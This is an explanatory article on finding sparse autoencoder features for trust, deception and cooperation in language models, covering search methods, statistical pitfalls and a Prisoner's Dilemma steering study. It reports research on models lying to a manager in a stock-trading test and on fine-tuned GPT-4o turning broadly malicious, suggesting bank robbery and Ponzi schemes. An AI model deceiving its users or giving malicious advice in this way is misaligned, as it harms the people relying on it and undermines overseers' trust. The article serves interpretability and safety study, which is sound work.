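# Finding features for trust, deception and other social concepts in language models

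## What a feature is, and what it would mean for one to represent trust

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As it runs, it turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, whose meanings nobody chose in advance. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what these numbers represent and how the model computes with them. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few active parts out of thousands or millions of possible ones. Researchers call these parts features.

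Some features represent straightforward subjects, such as a city or a type of programming error. Researchers also look for features that represent social concepts, such as trust, cooperation and deception. They hope that people could use these features to notice when a model is lying, or to make an AI agent more cooperative, by monitoring or changing a few numbers inside it. That depends on whether a feature labeled "trust" tracks trust itself, the word "trust", or something else that tends to appear in the same passages.

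### Directions in the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the vector and adds its output back. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

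Meaning seems to lie in directions in a model's activations. In the standard example, which uses vectors for single words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts in general have their own directions, and the more strongly a concept is present, the further the activations extend along its direction.

A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model surely represents more concepts than that. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model uses directions that are only almost at right angles, because many more of those fit. This causes interference, where one active concept looks like a faint trace of several others. The interference is tolerable when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most text, because two overlapping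 concepts then seldom occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when features were usually present, but represented more of them, with some interference, when they were rare. They thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, so superposition in large models remains a hypothesis, though a widely held one.

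### The sparse autoencoder and the steering equation

If many concepts share a small space, the task is to separate them again. Researchers record a model's activations on a large body of text and train an SAE to rebuild each activation vector x from a short list of ingredients. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

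f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_enc a list of learned offsets, and ReLU the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half, the decoder, adds up the features' directions, each in proportion to its activation:

x̂ = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_F d_F

The vector d_i is the direction of feature i, and F, the number of features, is much larger than the number of dimensions in x. The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small, on average over the text:

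loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 ‖d_1‖ + … + f_F ‖d_F‖)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with every active feature. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without this penalty, an SAE could reconstruct its input well without separating it into distinct features. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty, so a higher value gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Newer variants replace the plain ReLU. TopK, for instance, keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the others to zero.

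In a small made-up example, the residual stream has two dimensions and the dictionary has three features: bridges, with direction (1, 0); contracts, with direction (0, 1); and betrayal, with direction (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, with all offsets at zero, so each activation is the dot product of x with a feature's direction, or zero if that product is negative. A token about a bridge gives x = (2, 0). The dot products are 2, 0 and −1.2, the ReLU sets the −1.2 to zero, and the reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0), which equals x exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2, all of it from the penalty.

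Now suppose a token comes from a spy story in which one agent betrays another on a bridge, and the model has added two units of bridge and one unit of betrayal to the stream. Then x = (1.4, −0.8), and the dot products are 1.4, −0.8 and −0.2. Only the bridge feature fires, so the reconstruction is (1.4, 0) and the squared error is 0.64. The betrayal feature is zero even though the model added betrayal to the stream. Training would shift the weights to reduce such errors, and directions overlap far less in thousands of dimensions, but some interference of this kind remains.

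Steering uses the same directions to change the model. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, writes it as a single addition to the residual stream between one layer and the next:

x' = x + w d_i

The number w is the steering strength. A positive w pushes the model towards what the direction represents, and a negative w pushes it away. In the example, adding betrayal with w = 3 to the bridge token turns (2, 0) into (0.2, −2.4). The betrayal feature is now 1.8, but the bridge feature has also dropped from 2 to 0.2. This side effect occurs because changing one feature also changes any others whose directions overlap with it.

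Real dictionaries are much larger. Chojnacki used an SAE with 16,384 features on Gemma-2B, a small Google model. The model's stream has 2,048 dimensions, so the SAE had eight features per dimension. The largest of the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features. Across the three, fewer than 300 features were active on each token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The dictionaries could therefore miss up to 35 percent of that variance, so failing to find a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

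Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for a component inside the model and for the property of the world that the component stands for. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Here, "feature" always means the vehicle, which is one unit of an SAE with its activation and direction, and "concept" means the content. Training determines the vehicle, but philosophers have several rival theories about what determines its content. The content may depend on the inputs that activate the vehicle, or on the behaviour the vehicle leads to.

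### What counts as trust

Some features represent things that are easy to check for in a text. The best-known SAE feature, which Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and any reader can tell whether a passage mentions the bridge. Trust is harder to check for. It holds between parties and has a direction, so Katherine can trust Alice without Alice trusting Katherine. Passages often describe trust without using the word, as when someone leaves the house keys with a neighbour for the summer, and the word often appears in phrases that don't describe trust, such as "trust fund" or "antitrust law".

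Scholars of trust do not agree on what it is, either. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) compares five established models of human trust and lists twenty concepts used in them, including competence, honesty and risk. No concept appears in all five models, though this overstates the disagreement a little, since one model has "ability" where the other four have "competence". In some models, trust is an estimate of how likely someone is to behave well. In others, it is a set of beliefs about the other party's competence and intentions, and one model emphasizes emotional bonds.

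A widely used definition of trust comes from organisational psychology. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party (the trustor) expects the other party (the trustee) to do something that matters to the trustor, and is willing to depend on this even if it cannot monitor or control the trustee. Trust is needed only when the trustor has something to lose.

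Mayer and colleagues separate trust from perceived trustworthiness, which is the trustor's view of the trustee. Perceived trustworthiness has three components: ability, or skill in the matter at hand; benevolence, or goodwill towards the trustor in particular; and integrity, or adherence to principles that the trustor accepts. These are reasons to trust but, in their words, "not trust per se". Two people with the same opinion of a colleague can differ in whether they confide in that colleague, because people also differ in their general readiness to trust. A feature that fires on descriptions of honest and capable people would therefore represent trustworthiness rather than trust.

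Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from cooperation, which matters for research on language models because cooperation is much easier to measure than trust. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm done. Their other example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A player who cooperates may look trusting but have other motives. Debnath and colleagues nonetheless list cooperation, confidence and predictability among the concepts in Mayer's model, although Mayer and colleagues discuss all three mainly to distinguish them from trust. If specialists can confuse these concepts, a dictionary of features learned from ordinary text may well fail to separate them too.

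Economists measure trust with the trust game. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses a version in which a trustor with $10 sends any part of it to a trustee, who receives three times that amount and decides how much to give back. The amount sent measures trust, because the trustor can lose it, and the share returned measures trustworthiness.

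All of these definitions were written for people. *TRUSTMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) applies Mayer's definition to a language model, with the AI assistant as trustor and its user as trustee, and then alters that trust by steering. Under this definition, an assistant trusts its user when it acts on a claim that it cannot verify, such as a professional credential or a step that the user reports as done. The definition concerns behaviour and does not depend on what, if anything, the model experiences. An assistant can also distrust its user without refusing the request. For example, if it does not rely on the user's word that a backup exists, it can still explain how to wipe the disk and put a check for the backup first.

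### Mention, depiction and conduct

A "trust feature" might therefore track mention, where the text names trust; depiction, where the text shows a case of trust without naming it; or conduct, where the model itself acts in a trusting way.

| | Trust | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | An essay says that teams run on trust. | An encyclopedia entry defines lying. |
| Depiction | A woman leaves her keys with a neighbour for the summer. | A dealer winds back a car's odometer before a sale. |
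| Conduct | An assistant acts on a user's claim that it cannot check. | A model gives its user an answer that it has worked out to be false. |

A feature related to deception could respond to discussion of deception, to an instance of it in the text, or to the model's own deception. For the Golden Gate Bridge, the first two are nearly the same and the third has no ordinary counterpart. For social concepts, all three are distinct, and safety researchers care mostly about the third. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and deception but warned against reading too much into them, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

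Anyone who labels model outputs for deception has to make the same distinctions. The rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) does not count a model as deceptive if it quotes, explains or rejects a deceptive plan, or if it makes an honest mistake. A model that considers lying in its reasoning but then answers honestly is not deceptive either, because only the answer counts. A feature that tracks mentions or depictions of deception could fire in all of these cases. It could also fail to fire on a real lie, because a competent lie doesn't have to contain words about lying.

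Depiction and conduct are hard to separate in a language model, because it acts by writing text. In one common test, the model plays a stock trader who receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, which gives it a chance to lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) questions whether such a lie is deception, since the model may take itself to be playing a deceptive character for a user who is not fooled. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that someone reading from a script may deceive a listener even though the strategy came from the script, and that a model can likewise reproduce deceptive patterns from its training data or its prompt. The harm may be just as real, but a lie in a new setting does not by itself show that the model came up with the strategy. Conduct here includes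 borrowed strategies as well as original ones, but the model's output must itself be the deceptive or trusting act, and whether it is one is disputed in the stock trader test.

### When a feature represents a concept

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), which tests Anthropic's claims on an open model, uses a two-part criterion for representation as a working hypothesis. The criterion comes from *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023). Under this criterion, a part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if removing or changing it changes the role that the concept plays in the output. In Freiesleben's example, some part of a network is active whenever the network adds, and without that part the network can no longer solve addition problems that it used to solve.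 Most representation is approximate, and few cases meet the criterion perfectly.

The two conditions guard against different errors. A feature might fire on every instance of trust without influencing what the model writes, or it might greatly change the model's behaviour under steering but fire on inputs that have little to do with trust. Even meeting both conditions is not enough until someone specifies which instances of trust are meant. If a feature fires on the word "trust", and steering with it makes the model write about trust more often, it meets both conditions for trust as a topic. To show that it also represents the model's reliance on its user, researchers would need to find that it fires on instances of that reliance and that steering with it changes that reliance.

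Two measures make the first half of the criterion precise. Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature fires, which statisticians would call precision. Sensitivity is how often the feature fires when the concept is present. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages depict trust, and a feature fires on 50 passages, 45 of which depict trust. Its specificity is 90 percent and its sensitivity is 45 percent. A researcher who looks only at the passages where the feature fires will think it tracks trust well, because they won't see the 55 trust passages it missed.

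Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity, because researchers already have the passages that activate the feature, and a person or another language model can grade them. Templeton and colleagues had a model grade about 1,000 activations for each of a few simple features, and found that strong activations fitted the proposed meaning well and weak ones fitted it less well. Measuring sensitivity requires a fair sample of the concept itself, including forms that nobody thought of, and gets harder as the concept becomes more abstract. Templeton and colleagues reported more difficulty with it than with specificity.

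*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) partly solves this problem by having a language model write new passages similar to those on which a feature fires, then counting how often the feature fires on the new ones. Of 1,347 features that had scored well on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79 percent of the missed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of genuine examples, so poor writing does not explain the misses. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature does not fire wherever a narrower one does, so that a "math" feature misses passages on algebra.

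Most features did well on this test, but the test is lenient for a concept like trust. It measures how reliably a feature fires on text similar to the text that already activates it. A feature that fires only on stories about business partners could get a perfect score and still never fire on stories about patients who trust their surgeons.

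## How researchers search for the features of a concept

Researchers have to find a candidate feature before they can measure whether it tracks trust, but dictionaries are too large to read through. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In the largest, about 65 percent of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million live ones. Reading those at one per minute would take about 23 years without a break. Researchers therefore use search methods to make a shortlist, and the method affects what kind of "trust feature" they find.

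### Starting from a prompt

The simplest search uses a single text. Researchers run it through the model and the SAE, choose a token, and list the features most active there. When Templeton and colleagues did this for the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top result was the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Next came features for the word "bridge" in several languages, for words in phrases containing "Golden Gate", for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and for the names of landmarks. The search ranked the intended feature first, but three of the five features respond to wording. The documentation for Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, includes a less successful example. A user enters a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations* and asks for the features most active on the title, and the top result is a feature for the word "Great".

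Trust is harder to search for in this way. If the prompt contains the word "trust", the most active features on that token may well be features for the word itself. If the prompt instead describes a woman leaving her keys with a neighbour, it isn't clear which token to look at. Chojnacki nonetheless started from a prompt to find a trust feature, taking features that were active on the description of a game.

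A prompt can also fail to reveal a feature for a concept the model knows. Templeton and colleagues tested for this by entering phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", taking the five most active features on the last token, and having a person judge whether any of their labels singled out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to lack a feature. They estimated that a dictionary needs about a billion live features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

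Trust is common in text, so rarity should not keep researchers from finding a feature for it. But a model can represent a concept with several features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A model might similarly represent trust with features for reliance, risk and goodwill, none of which would look like a trust feature by itself.

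Using several prompts removes some of the irrelevant results. Templeton and colleagues kept only the features that were active on every text in a set, and often dropped those that were also active on negative examples, which lacked the concept. They sometimes had Claude write the texts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. Negative examples were especially important for images, because some features were active on almost any image. The Golden Gate Bridge feature ranked first for an image of the bridge after they excluded the features active on an image of Taylor Swift.

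This filter depends on how well the negative examples match the positive ones. If the positive texts are about friends who trust each other and the negative ones are about engine repair, features for friendship will pass. Stories about friends who distrust each other would make better negatives.

Requiring a feature to fire on every positive text can also exclude relevant features. Larger dictionaries tend to split general features into narrower ones. For example, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest of three dictionaries became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If trust splits into trust between friends, trust in doctors and trust in banks, no single feature will fire on all the texts, and the search will return nothing even though the dictionary covers the concept well.

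Once researchers have one relevant feature, they can look for others with similar directions. They measure this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles:

cos(d_i, d_j) = (d_i · d_j) / (‖d_i‖ ‖d_j‖)

Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist destinations abroad, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Searching near a known feature can find features that nobody would have thought to write a prompt for, but they are sometimes related by wording rather than meaning. Near an immunology feature were features for diseases and vaccines, and a separate cluster about legal and social immunity. A trust feature could likewise have features for trust funds near it, particularly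 if it is for the word itself.

### Attribution to an output

Attribution ranks features by their influence on what the model writes next, rather than by how active they are. Researchers pick two possible next tokens, a and b, and estimate how much each feature contributes to the model's preference for a over b:

attribution_i = f_i × (d_i · g)

Here f_i is the feature's activation, d_i is its direction, and g is the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the residual stream changes the gap between the two tokens' scores. The result approximates the effect of ablation, which means setting the feature to zero. Ablation is more accurate but requires a separate run of the model for every feature. In the cases Templeton and colleagues studied, the two measures had a correlation of 0.8.

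In one of their prompts, the model has to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and they compared the right answer, Sacramento, with Albany. The five features whose ablation had the largest effect were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible steps towards the answer. But the Lakers feature was the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature the 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effect, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution.

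In another prompt, which is closer to a social concept, John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete "John feels". The researchers compared "sad" with "happy" as completions. The top features by attribution were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Ranking by activation also found the feature for wanting to be alone, but the next two features fired on the "be" in "want to be" and on the word "alone".

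Templeton and colleagues describe the Bryant prompt as somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, attribution mainly found features related to the wording of the input or the output. Attribution also explains only one choice between two tokens at a time. It would suit a game where the model must answer "send" or "keep", but features for money or the game's rules could influence that choice as much as any feature for trust.

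### Searching the labels

Many researchers work with SAEs that someone else has trained and labelled. Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million features and other vectors. They can search the labels by meaning, or enter their own text and see which features fire on it. Google's research group PAIR has published a map of 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Readers can search the map's labels to see whether a given feature is present.

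A label search takes seconds and needs no examples, but it depends on the quality of the labels, which are usually another language model's summaries of each feature's top-activating contexts. A feature that responds when one person relies on another might be labeled "family relationships", and a search for "trust" could miss it. So a search without results doesn't show that the dictionary lacks a trust feature.

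Filtering out features that fire often can also hide good candidates. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) introduced a Neuronpedia tool that lists the top features for each token of a text and lets users hide those that fire very often. These are often noise, such as features that fire at the start of every sentence. But Lin had to loosen the filter to find a feature for words beginning with "z", because a general feature fires on more text than a specific one, such as a feature for "zebra". The feature Lin found fired on all 427 z-words from a Scrabble list. A general trust feature would presumably fire often as well, so a strict filter could remove it.

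### Ranking features by a contrast between groups of texts

A more systematic approach is to collect two groups of texts, one with the concept and one without, and rank every feature in the dictionary by how much its mean activation differs between them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) uses three groups. The paper studies the narrow vocabulary that small chat models use when answering open-ended questions about themselves. Answers from its main model, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, tend to be about the philosophy of mind.

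They gave the model 20 open-ended prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones on subjects like recipes and car repair, and collected 100 answers to each. They then chose eight nouns, including "consciousness", "reality" and "meaning", that were common in the open-ended answers and almost absent from the practical ones. These nouns divided the answers into three pools:

- Pool A has 1,633 answers to the open-ended prompts that contain at least one of the nouns.
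- Pool B has 367 answers to the same prompts that contain none of them.
- Pool C has 1,994 answers to the practical prompts, without the six that happened to contain one of the nouns.

For each feature, they computed the mean activation in each pool and combined the differences into a score:

s_i = ½ [z(A − B)_i + z(A − C)_i]

The function z puts the differences on a common scale by subtracting the average difference across all of the roughly 32,000 features and dividing by the standard deviation. A value of 5 means that a feature's difference is five standard deviations above the average. Comparing A with C finds features that distinguish talk about oneself from recipes and repairs, whatever the reason. Comparing A with B keeps the prompts the same, so the result depends more on the vocabulary.

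Because the score is an average, one large difference can make up for a small one. Suppose that both sets of differences have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A feature with mean activations of 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2 in the three pools gets two z-values of 8, so its score is 8. A feature with means of 3.0, 2.8 and 0 gets z-values of 1 and 15, and also scores 8, although it barely distinguishes A from B. Using the smaller of the two z-values as the score would avoid this.

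Which features score highly also depends on how researchers sort the texts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen sorted by nouns because they wanted to explain a vocabulary. If someone built pool A from texts that contain the word "trust", the ranking would favour features for mentions of trust. To find features for depictions of trust, they would need readers to sort the texts by whether one party relies on another, whatever words the texts use.

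The top feature, which the researchers labelled "philosophy-of-mind", scored about 29. To check that the ranking did not depend on a few unusual answers, they redrew the pools 500 times, sampling answers with replacement. In every redraw, the top feature stayed near first place and the twelve features they highlighted were in the top 50. Steering later showed that a label could still leave out much of what a feature did.

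They also used a permutation test to check whether differences this large could arise by chance. They shuffled the answers randomly into pools of the original sizes, computed the difference between A and C for every feature, and recorded the largest. Over 200 shuffles, this maximum averaged 1.43. The largest difference in the real pools was 31.55, and none of the shuffles reached it, which gives p < 0.005. The feature with this difference ranked only 15th by score, but the top-ranked feature's difference, 11.87, was also far above the average maximum from the shuffles.

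### Chance matches and topic confounds

The permutation test records the maximum because a search examines thousands of features at once. Suppose a researcher tests each of a dictionary's 16,384 features for a difference between trust texts and other texts, and none of the features is related to trust. About 819 features will still pass by chance at the common threshold of p < 0.05, and about 16 will pass at p < 0.001.

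Looking for large differences instead doesn't help much if there are few texts. With 20 texts in each group, roughly a hundred of these irrelevant features would be at least 0.8 standard deviations more active on the trust texts, which by convention is a large effect. With 1,000 texts in each group, probably none would exceed even 0.2. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume independent features with bell-shaped activations, whereas real features are zero most of the time. Filtering with a handful of prompts also lets irrelevant features through. If every feature fired at random on half of all texts, about 16 of the 16,384 would fire on all of five positive prompts and none of five negative ones.

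The easiest protection is to pick features using one set of texts and test them on another. Researchers can also divide the significance threshold by the number of features, which here means requiring p < 0.000003, or use a permutation test like the one above.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a statistical method called knockoffs. For each feature, the method creates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the labels of the texts. A classifier then predicts the labels from the features and copies together. An irrelevant feature should matter more than its copy to the classifier's predictions about as often as it matters less. The number of features that matter less than their copies by a certain margin therefore estimates how many irrelevant features matter more by that margin. The method keeps the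 features that matter more than their copies by a margin set so that irrelevant ones should make up no more than a chosen share of those kept.

Enkhbayar tried this on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. With a target of 10 percent false discoveries, the method kept 129 of 512 features. Enkhbayar concludes that the other three quarters are noise or spurious correlations. That conclusion is too strong, because a feature can also fail the test when a similar one already gives the classifier the same information. The 512 were also the most active of the dictionary's 32,768 features, so the test left out rarer features that might have been more specific.

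None of these controls removes topic confounds. If the trust texts are mostly about families and the other texts are about engines, features for family life will also differ between the groups in new texts, and collecting more texts only makes the difference more statistically significant. A permutation test does not help, because shuffling the labels removes the difference in topic along with the difference in trust. Researchers can address this with contrastive prompts, which keep everything the same except the concept. In one version of a story, a woman leaves her keys with a neighbour for the summer. In the other, the neighbour offers to take the keys, but she makes an excuse and hides them from him.

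Even careful matching may leave differences in vocabulary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features that supposedly represent reasoning respond to such differences. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest standardised difference between texts with and without step-by-step reasoning. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on the combination.

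For features that passed, they had a language model write texts that contained no reasoning but still activated the feature, and paraphrase real reasoning so that the feature stopped firing. No feature met all their criteria for representing reasoning. The test is strict, partly because it inserts the tokens in several ways and classifies each feature by its strongest response. A feature that fires on "wait" may be a useful sign of reasoning in ordinary text, even if it doesn't represent reasoning.

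Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity favours features that respond to particular words. A recurring word always affects the activations in much the same way, while reasoning takes many forms and spreads over many directions. They show in a simplified mathematical model that the sparsity penalty tends to keep the single strong direction and suppress the many weak ones. Trust also takes many forms, so a search for it could easily run into the same problem. Researchers could test a candidate feature by inserting words such as "trust" and "promise" into a car manual to see whether it responds to the words alone.

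### Selecting features by ablation

Researchers can also look for the features a model needs to recognise a concept, rather than those that differ between groups of texts. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) did this for anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*. They asked seven open models to name the emotion implied by each of 9,870 short texts, whose writers had reported their own emotions. They took features from SAEs for every layer of these models and narrowed them down in four steps.

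1. They removed features that fired on fewer than 1 percent of the texts. For each emotion, they kept the top 10 percent of features by mean activation at the last token of the prompt.
2. They set each remaining feature to zero and measured the change in the model's score for that emotion.
3. They kept the features whose effects were concentrated on particular emotions. To measure this, they computed the entropy of each feature's effects, which is 1 if the feature affects all six emotions equally and close to 0 if it affects only one. A feature with 90 percent of its effect on fear and 2 percent on each of the others has an entropy of about 0.27.
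4. They removed the strongest features together, in groups of increasing size, and stopped where adding more made little further difference.

This left between 121 and 518 features, with an average of 251, across eleven combinations of model and SAE. The number varied a lot between emotions. Fear had about 34 features on average, each with a large effect, while disgust had about 72 weaker ones, some of which also affected anger. If trust is more like disgust than fear, a search for one trust feature would find only a small part of the features the model uses for trust.

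Ablation rules out features that are active but don't influence the answer, such as many of those for punctuation. The remaining features may still rely on shortcuts based on words. To test for this, Shu and colleagues removed the texts containing words or two-word phrases strongly associated with one emotion. Adjusting the selected features still made the models better at naming emotions, by about as much as on the full set of texts.

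That control accounts for the words in the input but not those in the output. The method measures a feature's effect on the score of a word such as "fear", and the effects were largest in late layers, close to where the model chooses its next word. Some of the selected features might therefore help the model write the word "fear" rather than recognise the emotion. The same procedure could find features that a model uses to recognise trust in a story, but these may not be the features that matter when the model decides whether to trust a user.

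### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can also compare two versions of the model on the same texts. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this method to explain a surprising result of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice in a single area, it also began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, when a user asked a version trained on incorrect car maintenance advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

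Wang and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts and measured how much each feature's mean activation changed. From a dictionary of 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activation had risen, averaging the increase over nine misaligned models so that the result did not depend on one training set. They then steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making more than 10 percent of answers incoherent. Subtracting the same feature directions from the misaligned models made them less misaligned.

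They interpreted the features only after this. The one with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, fires on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a persona to play. Several of the others respond to sarcasm or satire, including one for sarcastic bad advice. Someone searching the labels for "malicious" or "harmful" could easily have missed these. Many of the ten features respond to the character of a long passage but fire on tokens with no obvious connection to it, so a search based on single tokens might have missed them too.

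Both models get the same prompts, so differences in topic don't confound the comparison. But fine-tuning can change a model's tone and style as well as its tendency to do harm, and features for any of these may become more active. Steering helps tell these features apart, because a feature that only reflects a change in style should not produce malicious answers.

The toxic persona feature was also a sensitive warning sign in some settings. Its activation rose when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, while the usual evaluation still found no misaligned answers. However, the feature was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, even though some of these models also gave answers that counted as misaligned. Those answers were milder and often barely coherent.

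Wang and colleagues point out that their case was relatively easy because they already knew about the bad behaviour, another model could grade it reliably, and the fine-tuning was short. To find a trust feature in the same way, researchers would need two versions of a model that differ in how much they trust their users, and prompts that reveal the difference.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a similar approach but selects the final features by hand. For each area of training, it first takes the 200 features whose activation increases most and the 200 whose activation decreases most, using a comparison that cancels out changes due only to the subject of the training data. It then gives priority to features whose labels concern jailbreaks, harmful content, manipulation, deception or mockery. Selecting by hand is quicker than steering with every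 candidate, but it favours features that resemble those in earlier studies, and a wrong label can put an irrelevant feature on the shortlist or keep a relevant one off it.

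## A search for a trust feature in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Chojnacki looked for features that change how a model plays a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma by steering with each feature that the game's description activated. The study's trust feature was not active on the description, and steering with it hardly changed the model's choices, although one would expect trust to matter in this game.

### The game

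In the prompt, the model and a partner each choose one of two investment projects, and the goal is "to earn as much money as possible". Choosing green is cooperation and choosing blue is defection, but the prompt doesn't mention cooperation, defection or trust.

| | Partner chooses green | Partner chooses blue |
|---|---|---|
| **Model chooses green** | $5 each | Model $0, partner $7 |
| **Model chooses blue** | Model $7, partner $0 | $3 each |

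The model earns more in a single round by choosing blue, whatever its partner does. It gets $7 instead of $5 if the partner cooperates, and $3 instead of $0 if the partner defects. But if both players choose blue, they get $3 each when they could have had $5. Cooperating can earn more if the same players meet again, because a player who defects now risks retaliation later.

Chojnacki first had Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open model, play 250 games of up to 50 rounds against a partner that chose at random. When the partner always cooperated, Mixtral defected in about 20 percent of rounds in some games and about 80 percent in others. The prompt was the same each time, and the only variation came from slight randomness in how the model picked its words. Chojnacki saw this unreliability as a reason to look for a way to control an agent's strategy from the inside.

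For the steering experiments he used the much smaller Gemma-2B and replaced full games with a single decision. The prompt lists the results of three rounds, and the model chooses a project for the fourth. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 64 possible histories. The prompt ends just before the name of a colour, and he measured the probability that the next token is "blue". In one example, the probability was 56 percent for "green" and 43 percent for "blue". To fit the small model, Chojnacki also cut a sentence saying that the game would last for an unknown number of rounds. Given this prompt, the fourth round may be the last, which weakens the case for cooperating.

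### Screening 2,339 features

Steering with all 16,384 features in the dictionary would have taken too long, so Chojnacki kept the 2,339 that were active on at least one token of the prompt. He added and subtracted each feature's direction for each of the 64 histories, for a total of 299,392 runs (2,339 × 64 × 2). He chose steering strengths by trial and error so that "green" and "blue" together kept nearly all of the probability. He took this as a sign that the model still understood the game, but it shows only that the model still named one of the two projects.

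He then summarised each feature's effect in one number:

δ = ⟨P(blue | +feature)⟩ − ⟨P(blue | −feature)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the average over the 64 histories. A negative δ means the model defects less when the feature is added than when it is subtracted. Chojnacki ran similar screens on Gemma 2 2B and the chat version of Meta's Llama 3 8B. Without steering, the probability of defecting was about 55 percent for the two Gemma models and about 70 percent for Llama 3.

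The table lists the features he singled out. For "trust" and "good/bad faith", it follows the paper's main text, which the appendix contradicts.

| Feature | Model | Defection when added | Defection when subtracted | δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Gemma-2B | 23% | 95% | −72 |
| Blue | Gemma-2B | 80% | 4% | +76 |
| Sacrifice | Gemma-2B | 22% | 69% | −47 |
| Change | Gemma-2B | 47% | 84% | −37 |
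| Trust | Gemma-2B | 47% | 50% | −3 |
| Environment | Gemma 2 2B | 34% | 84% | −50 |
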